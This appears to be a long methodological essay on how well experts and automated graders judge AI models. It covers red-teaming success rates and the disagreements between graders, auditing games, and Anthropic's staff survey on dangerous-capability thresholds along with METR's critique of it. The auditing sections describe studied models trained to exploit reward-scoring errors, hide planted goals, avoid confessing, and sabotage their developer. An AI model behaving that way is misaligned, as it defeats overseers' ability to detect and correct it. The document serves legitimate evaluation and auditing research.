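The evidence that AI is behind experts is weaker than the evidence that it is ahead. *TasteVal* scores models and experts on results, while most studies that find AI behind rely on reviewers' opinions, labels from other models or similarity to what people have published. Si's study did test ideas by carrying them out, but its AI ideas came from a model now more than two years old.

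Repeating that study with a current model would cost about $115,000 in payments to the researchers alone, at the rates Si and colleagues paid. Its 43 ideas would still be too few to tell whether reviewers can predict which ideas will work best. A study needs about 85 ideas to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between predictions and results.

Small experiments are far cheaper. Kanke spent between $15 and $24 on average for a set of five, including the cost of proposing them. An evaluator could run 85 such experiments for under $500 and have researchers and models forecast every result beforehand. Brier scores would show whose forecasts were better, though only for questions that an experiment this small can answer.

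## Red-teamers searching for failures

A *red-teamer* looks for inputs that make an AI model misbehave, for example by giving dangerous advice or insulting a user. Unlike the physicians and maintainers in earlier sections, who judged work they were given, a red-teamer has to choose what to examine, which makes the results much harder to interpret as a measurement.

A red-teamer who reports 12 failures has no natural number to divide by to get a failure rate, unlike a physician who grades 100 answers and fails 12. The number of attempts is a poor denominator, because the tester decides how many to make and how much they differ. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) reports 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to get Anthropic's early models to say something bad. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts. Some workers reused a template and changed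 only a word or two, which let them finish more paid tasks, but twenty near-copies of an attempt reveal little more than the first one did.

A single reproducible failure proves that a model can fail in that way, no matter how many attempts it took to find. A report of no failures is harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or the tester may have looked in the wrong places.

Red-teamers have to judge both where to look for failures and whether the model's response was harmful, and they can be good at one and bad at the other.

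### Rating the harm

Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rate, on a five-point scale, how well the tester had succeeded. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters after correcting for chance, was only 0.32 among the reviewers and the original tester. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the tester's rating.

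The first rise may come partly from the statistic, which treats scores of 3 and 4 as disagreeing as much as scores of 0 and 4. The second rise suggests that testers saw their own attempts somewhat differently from people who only read them. The researchers also deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

Raters can agree much better when they have a written criterion. *JailMeter* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 among three annotators on 100 items. In *Anecdoctoring* (2025), agreement among two people and an automated grader was 0.962 on an American sample but 0.650 on an Indian one, where one person was much stricter. Moving the cutoff for success by one point raised the agreement to 0.985, so nearly all the disagreement was about where on the scale harm begins.

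Most researchers now leave this judgment to software. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which only 13 used human annotation. Five papers developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. To see how much the choice of grader matters, Wan and colleagues applied eight automated graders to the same responses from Llama 2 and Llama 3. Wan also labeled 1,040 of the responses by hand and counted 48 as successful attacks.

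The eight graders were unanimous on 928 of the 1,040 responses (89%), but they flagged none of 918 of those. At least one grader flagged each of the other 122 responses, and all eight flagged only ten of them.

| Who judged | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Missed, of the author's 48 | Flagged but not counted by the author |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First author | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
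| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |

A researcher could conclude that Llama 3 was the safer model by using only the HarmBench classifier, or the less safe one by using only OpenAI's tool, but the author's labels show little difference between the two models. After correcting for multiple comparisons, only the gap found by OpenAI's tool was statistically significant. The HarmBench classifier mostly missed fake news and other misinformation from Llama 3. OpenAI's tool has no misinformation category, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs because it receives the response without the request.

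These mistakes are not visible in the totals. OpenAI's tool flagged 5.6% of all the responses, close to the author's 4.6%, but the author had not counted 45 of the 58 responses the tool flagged.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions rather than errors. One grader counts any response that doesn't refuse, while others are meant to count only responses that are harmful in themselves. Wan and colleagues varied their standard by topic. For weapons and hacking, a response that gave steps counted as harmful even if the steps wouldn't work, but fake news counted only if it could plausibly cause harm. They wrote this guideline after a trial round of labeling, so they seem to have worked out part of their rule by judging cases. One person then applied it, so the best automated grader's kappa of 0.81 measures agreement with a single judge. Wan and colleagues present that person's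 labels as a reference point rather than as the truth.

In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. Most considered human judgment more trustworthy than software. One said that "humans have a level of precision that models lack", and another wanted people to check whether automated verdicts match what people expect.

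The interviewees' own examples support a narrower claim, that the right person is needed. One researcher working abroad struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking weed were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. Another said that only a professional could tell whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Yet most interviewees described no particular criterion for choosing annotators, and none had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, so teams inside AI companies may be more selective. Testing annotators on items with known answers would show whether they have the precision that practitioners attribute to people.

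### Comparing success rates

Researchers often summarize red-teaming with an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that succeed, and use it to say that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these comparisons are unsound. They treat a success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a drug trial, and set two conditions for comparing two such estimates:

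- *Conceptual coherence*: the quantities being estimated must be worth comparing. Two-year survival on one drug against three-year survival on another would fail this condition.
- *Measurement validity*: each success rate must accurately measure the quantity it stands for.

One published comparison that fails the first condition gave a new attack method a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The older method got one response to each harmful request. The new method got 392, and the researchers scored the most harmful-looking one. If each response independently has a chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in k tries is

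1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%, so a method that almost never works would look nearly perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent a version of Llama 2 plain harmful requests with no attack method, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once in 50 tries. Most of the attack methods in an earlier study had scored below 60% on that model, although a different grader had judged them.

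A measurement can be invalid because the requests it uses are not really harmful. One dataset of requests that supposedly violate companies' policies includes a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests in its political category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if the model complied.

Validity can also fail because the grader makes different mistakes on different models. A reported success rate includes both the successful attacks the grader catches and the failed ones it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose half of all attacks truly succeed against each of two models, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. On model A, it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, so it reports a success rate of 46%. On model B, it counts 90% and 30%, so it reports 60%. The models are equally safe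 but appear to differ by 14 points. In practice, two automated graders often misclassified Claude 2.1's way of behaving safely as harmful, an error they rarely made on other models. Evaluators should therefore measure a grader's errors separately for each model they compare.

### Where testers look

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so testers' choices limit what a red-teaming exercise can find. Anthropic had trained its 2022 models partly on computer code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to get harmful code out of them. A few Anthropic staff who tested the models informally also found a successful type of attack that appeared nowhere in the crowdworkers' tens of thousands of attempts.

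Some crowdworkers were consistently more effective than others, which suggests skill. But the researchers measured effectiveness by how harmful the model's responses were. A tester who found the same failure repeatedly would score as well as one who found many different kinds, though a developer would learn much more from the second.

Instructions affect these choices too. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from one sentence to more than 500 words. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers, rewrote them to name particular harms in more or less detail, and gave the 45 resulting versions to an AI agent. The agent made 22,500 attempts against five models, and an automated grader judged the 20,812 usable results.

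| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The results for examples and definitions are less secure than they look. They come from comparing original sets that had each feature with those that didn't, and the five sets also differ in other ways. Feffer and colleagues did control which harm the instructions named and how specifically they named it. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under test (1.31).

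A low success rate may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the model. No people took part in the experiment, so the size of the effect on human testers is unknown. Language models are very sensitive to wording, and people may be less so. Still, human testers are also unlikely to find harms they weren't asked to look for.

### What finding nothing shows

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model that sometimes gives harmful responses would produce a clean result, with no harmful responses, by luck. On a fixed set of 520 prompts, the chance is 0.5% for a model that gives a harmful response 1% of the time and 59% for one that does so 0.1% of the time. A clean result is therefore good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. Similar prompts weaken the evidence further. If the 520 prompts come in families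 of ten whose outcomes correlate at 0.1, they are equivalent to only about 274 independent ones.

This calculation doesn't work for a person who adapts each message to the model's last reply. As Kaur points out, an expert who sends 100 such messages has run only one trial. A second trial requires another tester, or a fresh start with nothing carried over.

The value of one expert's clean search depends on how often that expert finds harm in unsafe models (h) and in acceptable ones (f):

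odds of unsafe after = odds of unsafe before × (1 − h) / (1 − f)

A tester's reputation for finding harm in every model is no reason to trust that tester's clean result. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and a tester searches it and finds no harm. If the tester finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, the chance that the model is unsafe drops to 10%. If the tester finds harm in 90% of unsafe models but also in 85% of acceptable ones, the chance drops only to 40%.

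Kaur invented these rates for illustration. To estimate real ones, an evaluator needs models with known flaws. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers find the flaws.

### Planted flaws

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. The model had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

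Only the fourth team had different access, so its failure can't be clearly attributed to access rather than skill, though access is the obvious explanation. Three successes in four attempts are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The same people can't repeat the test because they now know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI agent instead of human teams. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as inventing citations or subtly favoring one country's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. Averaged across the tools it used, its success rate was 51% on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. The groups had the same 14 behaviors and differed only in how the researchers planted and concealed them. A tester's hit rate on one kind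 of planted flaw may therefore be a poor predictor of their hit rate on another kind, or on flaws that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones.

Testers also need to search some models with no planted flaw, just as METR's maintainers reviewed patches known to be good. Someone who expects to find a flaw may report one that isn't there. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read conversations with an ordinary model and had to name the model's hidden quirk or conclude that it had none. The auditor correctly found no quirk only 8% of the time when a system prompt forbade the model to deny having goals, and about half the time with two other prompts.

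*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones. A person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behavior. With only two benign models, even an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would clear both a quarter of the time.

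### Overlap between testers

Two people who search the same model independently can also estimate how many failures neither of them found. Suppose tester A finds 20 failures and tester B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. A found 10 of B's 15, or two-thirds. If A is equally good at finding the rest, A's 20 failures are two-thirds of the total:

total = 20 / (10 / 15) = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The two testers found 25 different failures between them, so about five remain undiscovered. This estimate comes from capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many of those turn up in a later catch.

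The method assumes that A is no more likely to find a failure that B found than one B missed. Testers with shared habits violate this assumption. If the model really had 60 failures, independent testers with lists of 20 and 15 would share about five:

20 × 15 / 60 = 5

But if both testers learned from the same examples and try the same topics first, they might find ten of the same failures. The estimate would then be 30, half the true number. The evaluator would think five failures remained undiscovered when there were 35.

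The estimate can also be too low when the testers have never met, because some failures are easier for everyone to find. Suppose 20 of the 60 failures are obvious and 40 are obscure. Each tester has an 80% chance of finding any given obvious failure and a 10% chance of finding any given obscure one. Each will find about 20 failures, and they will have about 13 in common, nearly all of them obvious. The estimate is again about 30.

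*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) likewise treats a capture–recapture estimate as a minimum that covers only what the same sampling process could reach. If Anthropic had compared its crowdworkers' lists in 2022, the resulting estimate could not have accounted for the type of attack that only its staff had tried.

Overlap can also be too small. If a coordinator assigns medical questions to one tester and legal questions to the other, the testers will find almost none of the same failures, and the estimate will be far too high. An evaluator using this method should give both testers the same scope, keep their notes separate, and decide in advance when two failures count as the same one.

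The evaluator can check the estimate by planting flaws, ideally hiding some where testers rarely look. Suppose the two testers with 25 real failures between them also found four of ten planted ones. If the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones, the model has about 25 / 0.4, or 62, real failures rather than 30. This figure is rough because, with only ten planted flaws, finding four is compatible with anything from about 34 to 206 real failures. But a large gap between the two estimates is a good reason to bring in a tester with a different background.

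## Laboratory staff judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold

Some AI companies have promised stronger safeguards once their models can do certain dangerous things. Anthropic makes this promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, so before each major release it must decide whether the new model has crossed a threshold in the policy. In early 2026, one threshold was the ability to take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic worried that such models might speed up AI development so much that the company could no longer assess the risks in time.

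A red-teamer can prove that a failure exists by producing it once. Proving that a model can or can't do a whole job is much harder, especially if the question includes what the model could do with better tools.

### How the decision came to rest on 16 employees

Anthropic first tried to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold with *rule-out* tests, which are tasks that any model past the threshold should be able to do. A model that fails them is presumably below the threshold. Once models start passing, the tests no longer help, because the tasks cover only part of the job and a model that passes may still be below the threshold.

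Claude Opus 4.6 reached that point in February 2026. Anthropic's system card, which reports the model's testing, describes a task in which Opus 4.6 made a program for training a small language model run 34 times faster. The pass mark was a fourfold speedup, which Anthropic equated with four to eight hours of expert work. On another task, the model made a piece of low-level code 427 times faster with an experimental setup. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The company concluded that most of its automated tests could no longer rule anything out. It based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

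The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and *scaffolding*, the software that runs a model and manages its work. Eleven employees thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered "likely" or "already", because several had given inconsistent answers elsewhere, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The card's summary says that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become such a replacement.

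Anthropic justified asking its staff by arguing that measuring a model's effect on real research could be more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks. It deliberately included people who were not heavy users of the model, since heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but it acknowledged that people need experience with a model to judge it. In comments that supported the verdict, employees said that Opus 4.6 lacked research taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of context in large codebases.

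Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would mean that the model had crossed the threshold. It expected a model past the threshold to get many yes answers, from staff in most or all parts of the company.

Anthropic called the result a "gray zone" and didn't rely on it completely. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, the kind its policy required for a model past the threshold. Its security already met the required level. A wrong answer in the survey would therefore have changed less than one might expect.

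### METR's review of the survey

Anthropic used the survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR examined that argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material.

One of METR's more serious objections was to the answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The survey would have produced the same 0 of 16 whether every employee had put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

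The difference matters because a company may want safeguards long before a danger becomes likely. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected costs 20 times as much as protecting a harmless one unnecessarily. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, safeguards are worth having when

20 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. An answer of "under 50%" doesn't tell the company which side of 5% it is on.

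METR also thought the wording might have encouraged low answers. The survey's title named the safety level in question, and its first line said the results would be a main input in deciding whether to rule that level in or out. The table with the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

The follow-ups could have had a similar effect, since employees may feel more pressure in a direct conversation than in a survey. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure. But even without pressure, following up only the yes answers biases the result. Only employees who said yes get a chance to correct a misreading of the question, so the number of yes answers can only fall. Anthropic could have checked for this by also contacting a few of the 11 who said no.

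In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was more worried about groupthink and professional and social pressure among colleagues. Rewording the options or using a larger sample would not fix those problems.

One of the five employees never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic counted the response as a no and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its report and to add that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements in scaffolding. METR assumed both changes in its updated review.

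Sixteen people is also a small sample. If the 15 who answered had been a random sample of technical staff, their unanimous no would still be compatible with about 18% of the staff saying yes.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. That record of use did not exist when Anthropic had to decide on the release. METR judged the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate by itself.

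It also questioned whether full automation was the right thing to rule out, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either adding an answer option such as "under 1%" or letting participants enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to say how long each participant had used the model, and to track other signs of acceleration, such as how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were becoming more efficient.

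### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR distrusted the survey partly because developers in its own trial had misjudged how AI affected their speed. In the trial, published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

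Practice had not corrected the developers' mistake, probably because they had no useful feedback. A developer knows how long a task took with AI but not how long the same task would have taken without it. Employees at an AI company have the same problem when they estimate how much a model helps them. In the Opus 4.6 survey, estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that range may reflect real differences between jobs, but the survey can't show how much.

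The trial is weaker evidence about whether the model could replace a researcher. If Anthropic's employees overrated AI as the developers in the trial had, Opus 4.6 was further from the threshold than they thought, which would make their verdict safer. But METR objected only that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated, and the developers' overestimate in 2025 doesn't show in which direction the employees may have erred in 2026.

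The 19% slowdown is now out of date. In February 2026, METR reported a second experiment, in which developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers the estimated saving was 4%, and the interval again included zero. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks on which it would have helped most.

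A newer design avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, assigned at random, and had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This result compares the two models on a single task, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

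### What later system cards rely on

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview still has a section of staff survey results, followed by examples of how the model fell short of the company's own researchers and engineers.

By June, Anthropic was using a different threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes it as the ability to fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as AI and weapons development. This covers acceleration without full automation, which METR had said the February argument missed, but it compares the model with an elite team instead of one junior employee. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 was below the threshold because it scored lower than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation, and the company had already judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold.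 This argument works for a weaker model, but it depends entirely on the judgment about Mythos 5.

The staff's judgment was hard for outsiders to check. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

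For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's information. It received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed a staff member, and ran a few tests of its own. Anthropic's September system card then supported its conclusion by citing METR's work, the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, and a pace of progress in line with earlier trends. The two verdicts are therefore not independent. Any misjudgment by Anthropic's staff could have partly carried over to METR through the questionnaire and the interview.

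METR got much deeper access later that year. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the project took 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

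Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) again updated the threshold for automated AI research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain and called an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

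Four days after METR published this, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of a new model with different safeguards. Anthropic decided that the model did not cross the automated research threshold. The system card includes a report by METR on the model's capabilities. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes the decision, citing METR's estimate of the acceleration. He describes the general process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", though he thinks it usually produces good decisions.

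Better judges would settle only part of this dispute. When an indicator stands at 1.97, whether the company has reached "a factor of 2" depends on how it rounds, which indicator it uses and how much uncertainty it tolerates. The company can set those rules before it sees the numbers. Better judges would help with the remaining question of how capable the model is, but finding them requires a way to score their estimates.

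### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, called Cooke's classical model, for scoring experts who estimate quantities that nobody can yet measure. Analysts have used it for problems such as nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. Each expert answers the questions of interest and also a set of questions from the same field whose answers the analysts already know.

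For every question, an expert gives three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. For example, an expert estimating how many of 100 tasks a model will complete might answer 20, 45 and 70. The expert then believes there is a 5% chance the true number is below 20, a 50% chance it is below 45, and a 95% chance it is below 70.

The three numbers create four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Over 20 questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. To measure how far the actual counts are from the ideal, Cooke uses

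mismatch = Σ s × ln(s / p)

where s is the share of true answers that fell in a range, p is the share that should have, and Σ means adding up the four ranges. An empty range adds zero. The calibration score for N questions is then

calibration = probability that χ² with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2 × N × mismatch

The χ² ("chi-squared") distribution is standard in statistics. The score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

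With counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1, every s equals its p, so the mismatch is zero and the score is 1. With counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, each s is 0.25:

mismatch = 2 × 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.45) ≈ 0.805 − 0.294 ≈ 0.51

2 × 20 × 0.51 ≈ 20.4

Ten of the 20 answers fell outside the expert's ranges, when only two should have, so the expert was badly overconfident. The chance of a well-calibrated expert getting a χ² value this high is about 0.00014.

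| True answers in each range | What the expert did | Calibration score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | Matched the ideal | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | Made the ranges slightly too narrow | 0.62 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | Made the ranges too wide | 0.24 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | Made the ranges clearly too narrow | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | Was badly overconfident | 0.00014 |
| 0, 0, 18, 2 | Guessed too low every time | 0.000004 |

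The last row is the most relevant to a safety decision. An employee who always underestimates what a new model can do would score close to zero, even though 18 of the 20 answers fell inside their ranges. Because the score compares each person with the truth, it would also show an underestimate shared by everyone at the company.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be of any use, so Cooke also scores how informative the answers are. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that covers every expert's estimates and the true answer, with some room at both ends. The score is

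information = Σ p × ln(p / r)

averaged over the questions, where r is the share of the background range that each of the expert's four ranges takes up. Suppose the background range is 0 to 100. Quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15, while quantiles of 10, 50 and 90 score only 0.037.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores:

weight = calibration × information

Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst usually picks the cutoff that gives the combined estimate the best score on the known-answer questions. The analyst then scales the remaining weights to add up to 1, and the combined estimate is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

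Calibration affects this product far more than information does, because calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands. Suppose one expert always gives narrow ranges like the first example and has a calibration score of 0.00014, while another gives wide ranges like the second and scores 0.62. Without a cutoff, the cautious expert would get more than 100 times the weight of the overconfident one.

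### Weighted experts against a simple average

Weights that an analyst calculates from a set of questions will look good on those questions, so they need to be tested on others. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies that had used the method. They calculated weights from 80% of each study's known-answer questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good.

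On the questions held back for testing, the performance-weighted estimates were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat worse calibrated. Colson and Cooke decided the winner by multiplying the two scores, as the method itself does, so the gain in information outweighed the loss in calibration. An evaluator deciding whether a model is dangerous might reasonably care more about calibration, and so prefer equal weights, because an overconfident "no" could have very serious consequences.

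In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen raised the problem of testing weights on the same questions used to set them. He left out one question at a time and found no significant advantage for performance weights. Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method. Leaving out a question that an expert did badly on raises that expert's weight, and the test then uses the higher weight to predict that question. Holding back several questions at once reduces the problem, but leaves fewer for setting the weights.

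In 2015 Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe questioned whether experts who do well on questions with known answers also do well on the questions that matter. Cross-validation can't resolve this, because it only tests experts on other questions with known answers.

Chance also affects the weights more than the formula suggests. A perfectly calibrated expert is about as likely to score 0.2 as 0.9 on a set of questions, so the difference between two such scores means very little. The method is much better at identifying people whose estimates are unreliable than at ranking the rest. With 16 employees, a company could exclude those with very low scores and average the others' estimates with equal weight.

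### Questions that could test laboratory staff

To score its employees this way, a company would need questions that have numerical answers, resolve soon, and resemble the judgment it wants to make.

| Question | How the answer would become known |
| --- | --- |
| How many of 50 research tasks, drawn at random from last month's work, will the new model complete unaided? | Run the model and have researchers check the results without knowing the forecasts |
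| How much faster will the model make a particular training script in a day? | Run the model and time the script |
| How long will colleagues take to reach a set result with the new model, compared with the old one? | Assign the models at random, as METR did |
| How many of the code changes the model made this month will colleagues undo within 30 days? | Check the project's records |
| Could the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools? | Only if somebody builds the tools and tries it |
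| How much of the company's acceleration is due to AI? | No comparable company is doing the same work without AI |
| Will releasing the model lead to a catastrophe? | Too rare, and too late |

The first four could test staff, but the last two could not. The fifth, the question from the Opus 4.6 survey, falls in between. Its three months ended in May 2026, but if no replacement had appeared by then, either the model wasn't capable enough or nobody had seriously tried. A company could get a better answer by choosing a few junior roles at random and paying a team to try to automate them.

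Employees could also give a probability for each yes-or-no question, and the evaluator could calculate their Brier scores once the answers were known. This works only if they can state a number, as METR recommended, because nobody can tell whether an answer of "under 50%" was well calibrated.

Employees who forecast single tasks well may still misjudge a whole job. The known-answer questions should include tasks with vague instructions that take a week or more, since Anthropic's employees named week-long work with ordinary ambiguity as one of the model's main weaknesses. Employees often see a new model's benchmark scores early, so the questions should use results that don't exist yet or that only another team has seen. As with readers of AI text, the company would also have to repeat the test for new models, and Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months.

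Even a small trial would give employees prompt feedback on their estimates, which the developers in METR's study lacked. The trial might therefore improve their judgment as well as measure it.

### Reporting who the judges were

Outsiders can assess a verdict like Anthropic's only if the company reports how it was reached. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for what AI companies should disclose about tests of dangerous capabilities. They developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and other organizations. When people grade a model's answers, the standard requires the report to

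- describe the sample of graders
- describe the grading process
- state how much the graders agreed with one another

For an automated grader, the report should name the underlying model and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automated graders. For any test, it should say which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, which findings would prove the company's conclusion wrong, and whether the company committed to them in advance. It should also say whether there were notable disagreements about the results.

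The first version of the criteria covers chemical and biological benchmarks, so it doesn't formally apply to a staff survey about AI research. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as AI self-improvement. By these criteria, Anthropic's account of the Opus 4.6 survey was partly adequate. The system card described the sample and gave the original split of 11, three and two, so readers could see that the summary's 0 of 16 came after follow-ups. But Anthropic set no threshold in advance, and the card paraphrased the survey's key question instead of quoting it. METR's review later quoted parts of the survey.

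Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold details, such as when publishing them would help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies then show the details to an independent third party and publish a statement from it. METR's November assessment did something similar for commercially sensitive information, though readers still had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

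None of the standard's three requirements for human graders covers how often the graders are right. A requirement to report their scores on questions with known answers would close that gap. It would also suit the outside reviewers, whose record of judging models nobody has published.

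## Automated graders built from expert judgment and corrected by it

Experts are too slow and expensive to grade everything an AI system produces, so developers often use a few expert verdicts to build an automated grader that grades the rest. Psychologists studied simple versions of this long before language models existed. Meehl's 1954 finding that statistical rules usually predict better than clinicians has held up fairly well. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of predictions about health and behavior and found the rules about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%, with the two about equal in the rest.

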